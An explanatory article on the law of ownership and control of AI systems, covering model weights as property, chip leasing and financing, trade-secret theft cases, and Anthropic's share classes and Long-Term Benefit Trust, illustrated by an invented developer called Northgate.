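# Legal control of AI systems and compute when ownership changes

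## What is owned in an AI system and what counts as control

An artificial intelligence (AI) system such as ChatGPT or Claude is a collection of assets, and the law deals with each of them separately. The central asset is a model, whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that a computer learns from data during training. The system also depends on software, training data, specialised chips, the buildings that house the chips, contracts, passwords and people. The product usually carries one company's name, but that company rarely owns all of these.

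Legal control of AI systems concerns who may decide what happens to them, and what becomes of that power when the owner sells, merges, lists its shares, goes bankrupt or loses a dispute with a government. Company law, contract, secured lending, bankruptcy and export control each govern part of the subject, and lawmakers wrote most of those rules with other businesses in mind. "Control" means the practical and legal ability to decide how an asset or a company is used, and someone other than the owner may have it.

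### The parts and their usual holders

The law firm Morgan Lewis pointed out in *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) that a developer's own code and data tend to be entangled with things it licenses or rents from others.

| Part | What it is | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Files of numbers learned in training | The developer, often with a further copy at a cloud company |
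| Code | Software that trains and runs the model | The developer, mixed with open-source and licensed software |
| Data | Text, images and records used in training | Partly the developer, partly publishers and other outside owners |
| Chips | Processors that do the training and answer users | A cloud company or a leasing vehicle, sometimes the developer |
| Data centre | Building, power supply and cooling | A cloud company or a specialist landlord |
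| Contracts | Rights to computing power, data and customers' payments | Whichever company signed them |
| Staff | People who know how to train and run the model | Nobody; they can resign |
| Access keys | Credentials that open the servers and decrypt the weights | A few employees of the developer and of its host |

A developer's ownership of an AI system tends to be weakest in its compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power. Anthropic, which makes Claude, gets much of its compute through leases and cloud contracts. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) totals the deals in the prospectus for the company's share listing at $782–807 billion. The total includes about $161 billion to lease equipment from the chip designer Broadcom. It also includes minimum payments of $114.5 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon, which Anthropic owes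 whether or not it uses the capacity.

Amazon and Google hold stakes in Anthropic, and they and Microsoft also sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Access to compute can also end without a change of ownership. Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, allows either side to cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027.

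### Why weights are unlike a factory and chips are like one

A model's weights are files, and delivering them to a buyer means copying them. Unlike someone who sells a factory, the seller therefore still has the model after the sale unless it deletes every copy, including the backups, the copy at the cloud host and the older version on a research server. A copy is easy to keep, since a trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

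A buyer of model weights pays for a copy and for the seller's promise to stop using its own. The buyer can inspect the copy but can't be certain the seller has kept the promise, because no search can prove that no other copy exists. Similarly, a victim of theft still has a working model and has lost only the ability to keep others from using it. Encryption helps somewhat, because an encrypted copy is useless without its key. In practice, the handover may consist of passing on the keys and revoking the old ones, but that does nothing about a copy somebody has already decrypted. Courts have yet to settle what kind of property weights are, or whether they are property at all.

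Like ordinary goods, a chip is in one place at a time, and whoever hands it over no longer has it. Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide. An AI supercomputer contains tens of thousands of them and draws up to dozens of megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of American households, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). According to the same paper, detection would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many scattered sites.

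Officials can count and track such goods. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates a registry of chip serial numbers as feasible in the near term, and customs data as already usable for following shipments. It also reports that Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, contains counters that record how many operations it performs. With additional circuitry, a regulator could use those counters to enforce a limit on operations set by licence. This is the most technically ambitious of the monitoring proposals, and it cannot be assumed to work today.

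Unlike a factory's user, who normally has to be on the premises, a developer can run chips on another continent for years without an employee ever touching them. Control is therefore often split between the company that uses the chips and the company that could unplug them.

### Title, possession, decisions and profits

In ordinary speech, "owning" something covers at least four separate things. Title is the legal claim to be its owner, and possession is physically holding it. The other two are the right to decide who uses it and how, and the right to any income it brings in.

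Lawyers have long distinguished the elements of ownership from one another. In 1961 the legal scholar A. M. Honoré listed eleven "standard incidents" of ownership, which *Property*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out. The list has separate entries for the right to possess a thing, the right to manage it, the right to take income from it, and the owner's liability to lose it for debt. Another entry is what Honoré called residuary character, which means that the thing returns to the owner when a lease or any other person's right to it ends.

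Some theorists conclude that property is only a bundle of such rights, and that it is meaningless to ask who the real owner is when several people each hold part of the bundle. Others reply that ownership of movable goods such as cars and umbrellas means much the same thing nearly everywhere. The second view is useful for chips, which are movable goods that the title-holder can get back when the lease ends or the rent stops. The bundle view seems more useful for weights, because several parties can each have a working copy but differ in what they may do with it.

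In June 2026, a financing deal divided the four positions among four different parties. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged about $35 billion to buy Google-designed chips for Anthropic to use.

- Title lies with a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company set up to hold one asset so that its debts stay apart from its sponsor's. Apollo's Atlas SP unit established it to buy the chips and lease them to Anthropic, as Quartz (2026) reported.
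- Physical possession lies with whoever runs the data centres. The first capacity was to go to sites of the cloud company Fluidstack, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom, Apollo, and Blackstone launch platform to deploy 20GW of AI infra*.
- The right to decide what the chips compute lies with Anthropic, for as long as it pays the rent.
- The income goes mostly to lenders. The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 bln Anthropic chip deal* gives the split as roughly $6 billion of notes sold to banks, $24 billion sold to investors in asset-backed debt and $4.5 billion of riskier junior notes.

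But lenders can claim only what the SPV owes them, and anything left over belongs to its shareholders. According to Dong Jing's *标杆“芯片融资”交易*, a Chinese-language account of the deal, Atlas SP put in $800 million of equity and so in effect became the SPV's owner. If Anthropic stops paying, the SPV sells the chips to repay the lenders, and Anthropic loses its right to make decisions about them.

The same separation exists inside companies. A company holds title to its assets, while its shareholders own shares, which give them no title to any chip or file. Shareholders elect the directors, who run the business, but different classes of share can carry very different powers. When Anthropic listed in November 2026, its seven founders together held a single share with 50.1% of the votes, and a trust held another that elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens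 at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The trust's share carries no right to profits, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Members of the public who bought the ordinary Class A stock have a claim on the profits but cannot outvote the founders or the trust.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation (PBC). Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, a PBC is a for-profit corporation whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter.

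Courts enforce that duty lightly. A director meets it with any decision that is informed, free of conflicts of interest and not so bad that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. The people who are supposed to benefit cannot sue, because directors owe them no duty. Only shareholders can, and only if they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million is about 24,000 shares. PBC status widens what directors may consider but does not change who picks them.

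### Northgate, and six ways for control to move

Northgate is an invented AI developer, a Delaware public benefit corporation that somebody wants to take over. It owns the weights of one model, and a cloud company hosts a copy of them under licence. The 100,000 chips Northgate uses belong to a special-purpose vehicle, which leases them to Northgate and has pledged them to lenders. A trust holds the share that elects most of Northgate's board, and ordinary shareholders get the profits. This structure is a simplified version of arrangements that already exist.

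A **share sale** disrupts the AI system's parts least, because the company gets a new owner but the weights, chip lease, hosting agreement and employment contracts all stay with Northgate. Some of those contracts may contain a change-of-control clause, which lets the other side end or renegotiate the deal when control of the company changes hands, and employees may leave. The trust is a larger problem for the buyer, because someone who bought every ordinary share would collect all the profits but still face a board whose majority the trust had chosen.

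In an **asset sale**, the buyer acquires only the items listed in the agreement, not the company itself. Northgate can sell its weights, its code and whatever data it owns. It can't sell the chips because it doesn't own them, and the buyer has to recruit the staff one by one. Licences that Northgate holds from others often complicate the sale, because it generally can't transfer a non-exclusive licence, meaning one that the licensor can also grant to other people, without the licensor's consent.

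Section 271 of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* also requires a majority of the voting stock to approve a sale of "all or substantially all" of a company's assets. The statute doesn't define the phrase. According to a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2022), courts ask whether the assets are quantitatively vital to the company and whether the sale is out of the ordinary and substantially affects the company's existence and purpose. Selling Northgate's only model would very probably meet that test. A developer that sold an old model and kept three newer ones probably wouldn't need a vote. A company also doesn't need a vote to move its weights into a wholly owned subsidiary, unless its charter says otherwise, but section 271 still counts the subsidiary's assets as the parent's.

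In a **merger** of two Delaware companies, all the property and rights of the company that disappears pass to the survivor without separate transfers, under section 259 of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* (2025). Its debts pass too, and creditors keep their claims on particular assets. If Northgate merged into a larger company, the survivor would own the weights and owe the rent, and the SPV would still own the chips. The trust's special share would be in a company that no longer existed, so the trust would keep its power to choose directors only if the merger terms recreated it.

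A **licence** gives permission to use something that the licensor still owns. The cloud company already has a copy of Northgate's weights and may run it for the purposes in the agreement. The licence does not transfer title, chips or staff. How much control the licensee gains depends on the terms. A right to answer customers' queries with the model gives far less control than a right to modify it and build successors from it.

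**Foreclosure** is how a lender enforces a security interest, which is the right to take and sell a named asset if the borrower fails to pay. The lender can take only that asset. If Northgate stopped paying rent and the SPV defaulted, the lenders could sell the 100,000 chips. Northgate would keep its weights but have no chips of its own to run them on.

If Northgate had borrowed against the weights themselves, its shareholders would have had little protection. Section 272 of the Delaware statute does not require a shareholder vote when a company pledges assets, unless the charter does, or when the lender later sells them. If a charter clause giving shareholders a veto over asset sales took effect on or after 1 August 2023, it does not stop a lender's sale unless it expressly covers one. A trust that relied on a general veto of that kind might be unable to stop the company's only model from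 going to a creditor.

Finally, a court or government can issue a **state order** that compels a sale of shares or particular assets, or takes an asset for the state. The order determines what is transferred. Chips are easy to identify and locate because they are physical objects at an address. An order to hand over weights produces a copy, but others may remain, including the one at the cloud company. Staff are the hardest to transfer by order, because courts do not ordinarily make people work for an employer they have not chosen.

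## Whether model weights are property

A company that wants to sell its model weights, borrow against them or sue a thief needs some legal right in them. Legislators didn't write copyright or trade secret law with weights in mind, so lawyers have to fit weights into categories meant for books, software and secret recipes. Patents help little, because they cover inventions such as a new training method, not the numbers a training run produces.

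### Copyright without an author

Copyright would suit model weights, which are easy to copy, because it lets the holder stop even strangers from copying them. In the United States, however, only a work with a human author qualifies. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tested that rule by applying to register a picture and naming as its author the "Creativity Machine", an AI tool he had built. The Copyright Office refused, and in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) a federal appeals court upheld the refusal because the copyright statute requires a human author, according to Penn Libraries. *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026.

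Thaler's case was easy because his application named no human author. The Copyright Office addressed harder cases in a January 2025 report, which Ham quotes on a blog. Its position is that someone who uses AI as a tool may get copyright in the result, but nobody does where the AI "determines the expressive elements".

Sousa e Silva (2024) observes in *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* that nobody writes weights one by one. An automated process generates them after engineers prepare the data and design the network. Developers can reply that the process is their tool. They choose and clean the data, set the training objective and write many of the example answers that the model learns from later in training.

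They can also point to *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic with pictures from the image generator Midjourney. The Copyright Office withdrew protection from the pictures but kept it for the text and for the selection and arrangement of the parts, according to Built In's *AI-Generated Content and Copyright Law*. Being only numbers does not disqualify weights from copyright either. Compiled software is also numerical and unreadable by humans, as Sousa e Silva notes, and copyright covers it.

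Model weights differ from compiled code because a compiler translates instructions that a programmer wrote, and training has no such text to translate. Engineers cannot predict the value of any weight, and a second run from a different random start gives different numbers. Their choices of data and settings look more like a method, which US copyright does not cover. The expense of training does not support a copyright claim either, because the Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) that effort alone does not create copyright. A creative selection of training data might give the data set copyright protection, but someone who copies only the weights has not copied that selection.

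The argument against copyright in model weights seems stronger, at least in the United States. A developer still has copyright in the code its employees wrote, but a buyer would be unwise to pay much for copyright in the weights. The European Union also has a database right, which protects investment and does not require an author. However, it covers collections of independent items, and a single weight has no meaning apart from the others.

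### Other people's works inside the weights

Whoever holds the weights may also face copyright claims from the owners of works used in training. In November 2025, courts in London and Munich ruled a week apart on whether weights contain such works.

The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion, in England. Stability did not deny copying Getty's pictures for training. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains that Getty dropped that part of its claim because Stability's witnesses testified that all the training took place on servers outside the UK. Getty still claimed secondary infringement, which means dealing in infringing copies that someone else may have made. It had to show that Stability had brought the model into the UK or dealt in it there, that the model was an "article" and an "infringing copy", and that Stability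 knew or had reason to believe that it was one.

Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims* reports that the judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that an intangible thing can be an article but held that an infringing copy must contain a copy of the work. She found that Stable Diffusion's weights store none of Getty's works and are "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training, as quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory.

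Smith gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025, saying the point could have "far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and software (Tobitt, 2025). Getty argues that a model is an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright there, whatever its weights contain. The case went to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

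In Munich, the music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over song lyrics and largely won. The court found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorised the lyrics. According to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, the court took it as evidence of memorisation if a model repeatedly gave the same or nearly the same text in answer to simple prompts, without searching the internet. It did not matter that the models held the lyrics as probability values rather than plain text. German law allows copying for text and data mining, but the court applied that exception only to the preparation of training material and not to memorisation in the weights, as Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*.

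OpenAI decided to appeal, according to MLex's *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization' question*. It could argue, as the guest post *Lost in (incidental) memorization* explains, that rare and unintended memorisation counts as incidental inclusion, which EU law permits.

The two rulings, which The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* presents as direct opposites, do conflict over how much a stored pattern counts, but the evidence also differed. GEMA could show that the model in its case output lyrics, whereas Smith found that Stable Diffusion contained no Getty pictures. A model that reliably reproduced particular photographs might do worse in London than Stable Diffusion did.

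American courts have said less about whether weights are copies of the works used in training. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025) did not ask this question and considered memorisation only as a possible harm to the market for the books. In a May 2025 report on training, however, the US Copyright Office saw a strong argument that copying the weights of a model that has memorised a work also copies the work.

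While the English ruling stands, a buyer can bring weights trained abroad into the UK without dealing in infringing copies, provided the weights store no protected works. If Getty wins its appeal, the location of the files will matter a great deal. Offering the weights for download in the UK would count as importing them, but running the model on foreign servers for British customers probably would not, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). A buyer that had followed the litigation could hardly claim it had no reason to suspect infringement.

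The Munich reasoning is riskier for a buyer, because each new copy of the weights is also a new copy of any text memorised in them. The court ordered OpenAI not to store the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany, according to a case summary by HLC. A buyer that loaded similar weights onto a German server could therefore infringe copyright itself, even if it had no part in the training. Blocking lyrics in the model's answers would not solve this, because the copy in the weights also infringes. The buyer could keep the weights out of Germany, pay for a licence or have the seller promise to cover any claims. In a share sale, the company also comes with its liability for past copying.

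### Secrecy as the main protection

Trade secret law protects valuable information against people who obtain it wrongly, and it does not ask for an author. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, an owner who sues has to establish several things:

- The information is of a business, scientific or technical kind. Its form does not matter, so computer files qualify.
- The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.
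- It has economic value because others who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily work it out by proper means.
- It relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce, or one intended for it.
- The defendant acquired, disclosed or used it without consent, and knew or had reason to know that someone had got it by improper means, such as theft, bribery or breach of a duty of secrecy.

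Unreleased weights fit this description well. Customers send questions to the model and get answers without receiving the weights, and rivals would pay a great deal for them. The owner's security is the element most open to dispute, particularly when a cloud company and dozens of engineers can access a copy.

The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Takings Clause, so the government may have to pay compensation for taking them. A trade secret owner has narrower rights against private parties than the owner of a chip does. The Defend Trade Secrets Act expressly permits independent discovery and reverse engineering, so a rival that independently trains an equally good model owes the first developer nothing.

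A developer that posts its weights for anyone to download loses trade secret protection for them and has to rely on the terms of its licence, although it may still keep its training data and methods secret. A thief who publishes the weights can also end the protection. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court overturned an order against a man who had reposted leaked code for unlocking DVDs, because the code had probably spread too widely by then to be secret. The owner can still sue the original thief for the loss, but few thieves could pay damages that cover the loss of a frontier model.

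### How prosecutors proved a theft of AI secrets

Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019, stood trial in January 2026 for taking AI secrets from the company. The secrets were designs rather than model weights. They covered Google's AI chips and the machines, networking and software that join thousands of chips into a supercomputer. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding pasted material from Google's files into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded more than 1,000 files to a personal account. He also founded a Chinese start-up, Zhisuan, without telling Google.

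Prosecutors sorted the secrets into seven categories and charged both theft of trade secrets and economic espionage for each. Theft of trade secrets requires that the defendant intend to benefit someone other than the owner, and intend or know that the theft will harm the owner. Economic espionage requires that the defendant intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government or a body or agent connected with it.

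The indictment listed badge-controlled buildings, logs of file transfers, restricted access and confidentiality agreements as evidence that Google had guarded the information. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026), the defence replied that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents at issue, that some of the documents had no confidentiality notice and that patents had already disclosed part of the contents. The defence also argued that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, but copying a secret without permission is enough for theft if it is done with the required intent. The jury convicted him on all 14 counts.

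In August 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding on the seven espionage counts of which he had been convicted, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), but the theft convictions stood. Ding had finished the uploads in question by April 2023, and Chhabria found that evidence of a plan to make money from the Chinese government dated only from September to December of that year. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reported that Ding was sentenced to a day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, and Ding is appealing his conviction.

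The case is encouraging for a developer trying to prove a claim over stolen weights, since wide internal access and poor labelling did not defeat the claim there, but it is less encouraging as a deterrent to theft.

### What contracts add

A contract can forbid things that trade secret law allows. Google's employment agreement barred staff from taking on other work related to Google's business and from keeping any document with confidential information after they left. An agreement with a cloud host can set where the host may store the weights, who may open them and when the host must delete them. Developers also use their terms of service to forbid customers from training rival models on their models' answers. Trade secret law may not apply to such a customer, who never has access to the weights.

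A contract binds only the people and companies that agree to it. If an engineer breaks a confidentiality agreement by passing a model's weights to a friend, the developer can sue the engineer for breach of contract, but not the friend, who never agreed to keep the weights confidential.

Even against a party to the contract, a promise is only useful to the extent that it can be checked. In December 2023, after Google noticed some later uploads, Ding signed an affidavit saying he had permanently deleted all the non-public material he had from his job. The following month, the FBI searched another of his accounts and found more than 1,000 confidential files.

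### What Northgate's buyer receives

Suppose a buyer pays Northgate for "the model" in an asset sale. Along with a copy of the weights and the keys to it, a careful agreement would transfer:

- Northgate's copyright in its code, and any copyright that may exist in the weights.
- its trade secret rights, including the right to sue over thefts that happened before the sale.
- the benefit of its confidentiality agreements with staff and the cloud company, where those agreements allow a transfer.

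Northgate would have to give up its own copies. It would also have to promise to keep the weights secret, because a leak from a forgotten backup would destroy the buyer's secret too. The cloud company could lawfully keep its copy for as long as its licence lasted.

Suppose an engineer took a copy of the weights before the sale and sold it to a rival company. The buyer can sue the engineer under the Defend Trade Secrets Act and, if the confidentiality agreement was transferable, under that agreement too. The buyer has no contract with the rival, but the Act applies if the rival knew or should have known that the weights were stolen. A court can order the rival to stop using them and to pay damages. In extraordinary circumstances, it can also order the files seized without warning. The buyer has three years to sue from when the owner discovered the theft or should have.

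A company that received the file innocently is not liable for what it did before it had reason to suspect a theft. The buyer should write to the company at once, so that any later use is made with knowledge of the theft. If the engineer posts the weights online and thousands of people download them, the buyer's trade secret is probably gone. The buyer could then sue those people only for copyright infringement, and it probably doesn't hold a copyright in the weights.

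A stranger abroad is even harder to reach. The Act covers foreign conduct if the offender is American or if an act that furthered the theft took place in the United States, such as copying the weights from a server there. But a judgment has little effect on a company with no American assets unless a court in its own country will enforce it. Prosecution may not work either. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old case against the Chinese company Pangang, and Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* says the criminal courts are often the hardest place to get a result.

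Governments can also use sanctions. In October 2026 the State Department imposed them on Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies linked to Ding, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Sanctions can make it costly to do business with whoever holds a stolen model, but the holder can keep running it.

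## Founder shares and purpose trusts that hold control apart from ownership

The simplest lawful way to get control of a model is to buy the company that owns it, but the company's charter, the founding document it files with its state, can prevent this. Under Delaware law, each share carries one vote unless the charter provides otherwise. The charter may create classes of shares with many votes, one vote or no votes per share, and may give one class the right to elect particular directors.

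Most founders who want to keep control use high-vote shares. Suppose founders hold 100 shares with ten votes each and the public holds 900 with one vote each. The founders own 10% of the company but cast 1,000 of the 1,900 votes, or about 53%. Their share of the vote shrinks as the company issues more stock to the public. Another 200 public shares would cost them their majority, leaving them with 1,000 of 2,100 votes, or about 48%.

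Big investors have fought these structures for years without much success. Of the companies that went public in the US in 2025, 41% had more than one class of share, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter cited in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

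### Anthropic's five classes

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 under the ticker ANT. The company and some existing holders sold 980 million Class A shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.3 billion. The Tech Portal ranks the sale as the largest initial public offering on record. Anthropic sold 956,351,354 of the shares, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026), so the company received about $79.4 billion before fees. Six chip and cloud companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of stock privately. The shares opened at $111.50.

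Class A is the only class on sale to the public.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, staff and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N (Anthropic's) | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Same as Class A |
| F | Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
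| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

Anthropic's Class N shares carry a financial stake but no general vote, the opposite of Class F. Amazon holds 1.92 billion of them and Alphabet, Google's parent, holds 1.79 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). Together the two companies hold two-thirds of the class, worth over $300 billion at the offer price. Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund holds another 846.8 million, roughly 5% of all the company's stock, according to Lichtenberg.

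A Class N share generally converts to a Class A share when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold its whole stake to one such buyer, the buyer would hold about a fifth of all Class A shares, including the newly converted ones, and 10% of the general vote. The other Class A holders would lose that 10%, because the founders' percentage wouldn't change.

### The founders' share

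Class F has no fixed number of votes. If the Class A shares carry *V* votes between them, the single Class F share carries *V* × 50.1/49.9, or slightly more than *V*. Anthropic can therefore issue any amount of Class A stock without reducing the founders' share of the vote, which ordinary high-vote shares don't allow. In September 2026, CNA's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* cited a report by The Information that the design is modelled on one at the software company Palantir. Anthropic was then asking its existing shareholders to approve the plan.

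The founder share is more important to the founders because each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, and the votes tied to that equity would go with it.

Each of the seven founders has one vote in Founder LLC, and a majority normally decides how the LLC votes its Class F share. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, thus needs three other founders to agree with him. Some decisions have a higher threshold, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which covers the final prospectus. If the founders can't form a majority, the Class F share generally follows the split among the Class A votes cast, provided there is a quorum, so the Class A holders in effect decide the matter. Seven founders can't tie if they all vote yes or no, but abstentions or the departure of one founder could produce a deadlock.

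Founders can vote their own Class A shares however they like. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* calculates from the prospectus that these shares give each founder another 1.6% of the general vote. If all seven vote the same way, they have about 61% of it.

The Class F share has no expiry date. It starts to lapse once the LLC has had fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row. The founders would keep control for another 450 days, after which Anthropic takes the share back without payment. Dissolving the LLC can also end the share.

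Once Class F has gone, Anthropic's board becomes staggered, with directors in three groups of similar size who serve three-year terms. Companies once widely used staggered boards to slow hostile takeovers, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains. A bidder that wins every seat up for election in one year still has to wait for the rest. While the trust keeps its power, a bidder can't get a majority of the board however long it waits, so the delay would matter most if the trust had also lost that power.

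### What a buyer of 30% would get

The trust fills four board seats, and the holder of the Class F share normally decides who fills the other three, so no other shareholder can be sure of electing even one director.

Buying 30% of the Class A shares would cost a fund about $185 billion at the offer price. This assumes about 7.4 billion Class A shares, because a founder's remaining stake of roughly 240 million shares is 3.2% of the class. The fund would hold about 15% of the general vote (30% of 49.9%). It could use those votes to help elect the three ordinary directors, though the founders could outvote it, and it would have no say over the four Class T directors.

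If the founders deadlocked, the fund's influence would double to 30% of the total vote. The Class F share's votes would then split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so 30% of them would match the fund's vote. The fund would still have no vote on Class T directors.

The trust can do little beyond electing directors and giving advice. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic's prospectus expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. To remove Dario Amodei, the trustees would have to replace directors until the board was willing to fire him. Those directors owe their duties to the company, so they can't simply follow the trust's orders.

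### A trust with no beneficiaries

In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for named people, who can sue if the trustees misuse it. In a purpose trust, they hold it for a stated purpose instead. Courts traditionally disliked such trusts unless they were charitable, because nobody had an obvious right to enforce them. Delaware allows them for almost any achievable purpose and lets the trust's creator name an enforcer in its founding document.

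Anthropic's trust exists to help the company balance profit with its public benefit, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) defines as responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The public can't sue the trustees. Only Anthropic and groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough can enforce the Trust Agreement, the contract that governs the trustees, even though the trustees are supposed to act as a check on both.

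This clause may be less alarming than it sounds. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety commitments at AI Lab Watch, worried that "enforcing" the trust might be a way to overrule it. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024), his analysis of the charter he had obtained from Delaware, relays advice that the clause is normal in the state and matters only if the trustees break their own rules. He could not verify this because Anthropic had not published the Trust Agreement. Without it, outsiders didn't know how large a stake stockholders needed to enforce the trust, how long they had to hold that stake, or what else the agreement allowed.

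Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023, and the trustees choose their successors. By the time of the listing, the only original trustee left was the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees were Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty.

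### Who can change or end the trust's powers

Delaware law normally gives a class of shares its own vote on a charter amendment that would reduce the class's powers. Under that rule, the trust could veto such an amendment because it is the only holder of Class T shares. But what Anthropic calls failsafe provisions let a sufficiently large majority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the required majority was to rise over time because the trust's legal designers expected the need for commitment to grow with the power of the technology.

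Under the charter that Stein-Perlman read in 2024, amending the trust's terms required a special majority of stockholders, known as the "Transfer Approval Threshold", and the agreement of at least 75% of the directors, or four members of a five-person board. The trust was due to elect three of the five directors by May 2027, or eight months after the board found that the company had raised $6 billion, if that came first. Once it had done so, at least two of the directors it had chosen would have to vote for any amendment reducing its power.

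Stein-Perlman accepted that this was strong protection against a charter amendment. He was more concerned that stockholders might get the same result through the unpublished Trust Agreement. He also couldn't tell who had the power to assemble the stockholder vote, since Anthropic hadn't disclosed who held which kinds of stock. He found two clauses hard to reconcile, because one seemed to forbid Anthropic from disempowering the trust at all while Class T stock existed.

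The listing moved the power to overrule the trust towards the founders. Other Class A holders now have less than 39% of the general vote, so they can't overrule it without the founders. The founders can if the employees join them, according to Mowshowitz's close reading of the prospectus. The employees' Class E votes exist for special matters of this kind. They are almost entirely proportional to the shares each employee has pledged to charity, and they expire with the Class F share.

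An employee who has given away most of their stock has less reason than an ordinary investor to favour profit over safety, which is presumably why Anthropic chose this rule. But employees work for the founders, so they are hardly independent in a dispute between the founders and the trust.

### Five ways out

Under Delaware law, the board has to approve a charter amendment, a merger, a sale of substantially all the assets or a move to another state before stockholders vote on it. At Anthropic, directors elected by the trust can therefore stop such a proposal from reaching a vote, and the founders can defeat any that does. If those directors and the founders agree, public shareholders can't block an ordinary transaction, and the important question is how much of the trust's power would remain afterwards.

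Anthropic's lawyers plainly anticipated an exit by charter amendment, and the special votes described above apply to it. The statutory rule for giving up PBC status is much looser. Since 2020, a Delaware PBC has been able to become an ordinary corporation with board approval and a simple majority of the votes, rather than the two-thirds previously required. Unless Anthropic's charter requires more, the Class F share alone can supply that majority.

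Mergers are riskier because they can remove a class's rights without amending the charter, by converting the old shares into whatever the merger agreement provides. In *Warner Communications v. Chris-Craft* (1989), a Delaware court refused preferred shareholders a separate vote on a merger that replaced their shares, because the charter protected them only against changes to its terms. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed such a vote because the charter also covered changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". That wording could determine whether the trust had its own veto over a merger or had to rely on the directors it had picked.

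The one early warning in Anthropic's 2024 charter was a requirement that the company give the trust five calendar days to intervene before selling or transferring stock with at least half the total votes. Stein-Perlman would have preferred a 2% threshold, since a buyer could gain a great deal of influence with far less than half the votes. If the clause was still in force in 2026, issuing the Class F share, which carried 50.1% of the votes, should have triggered it.

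Selling all the assets would leave the Class T share intact but nearly useless, because the trust would still elect most of the board of a company that held cash instead of Claude. The buyer would owe the trust nothing unless the sale agreement required it, so the four directors would have to secure any protection they wanted in the contract before approving it.

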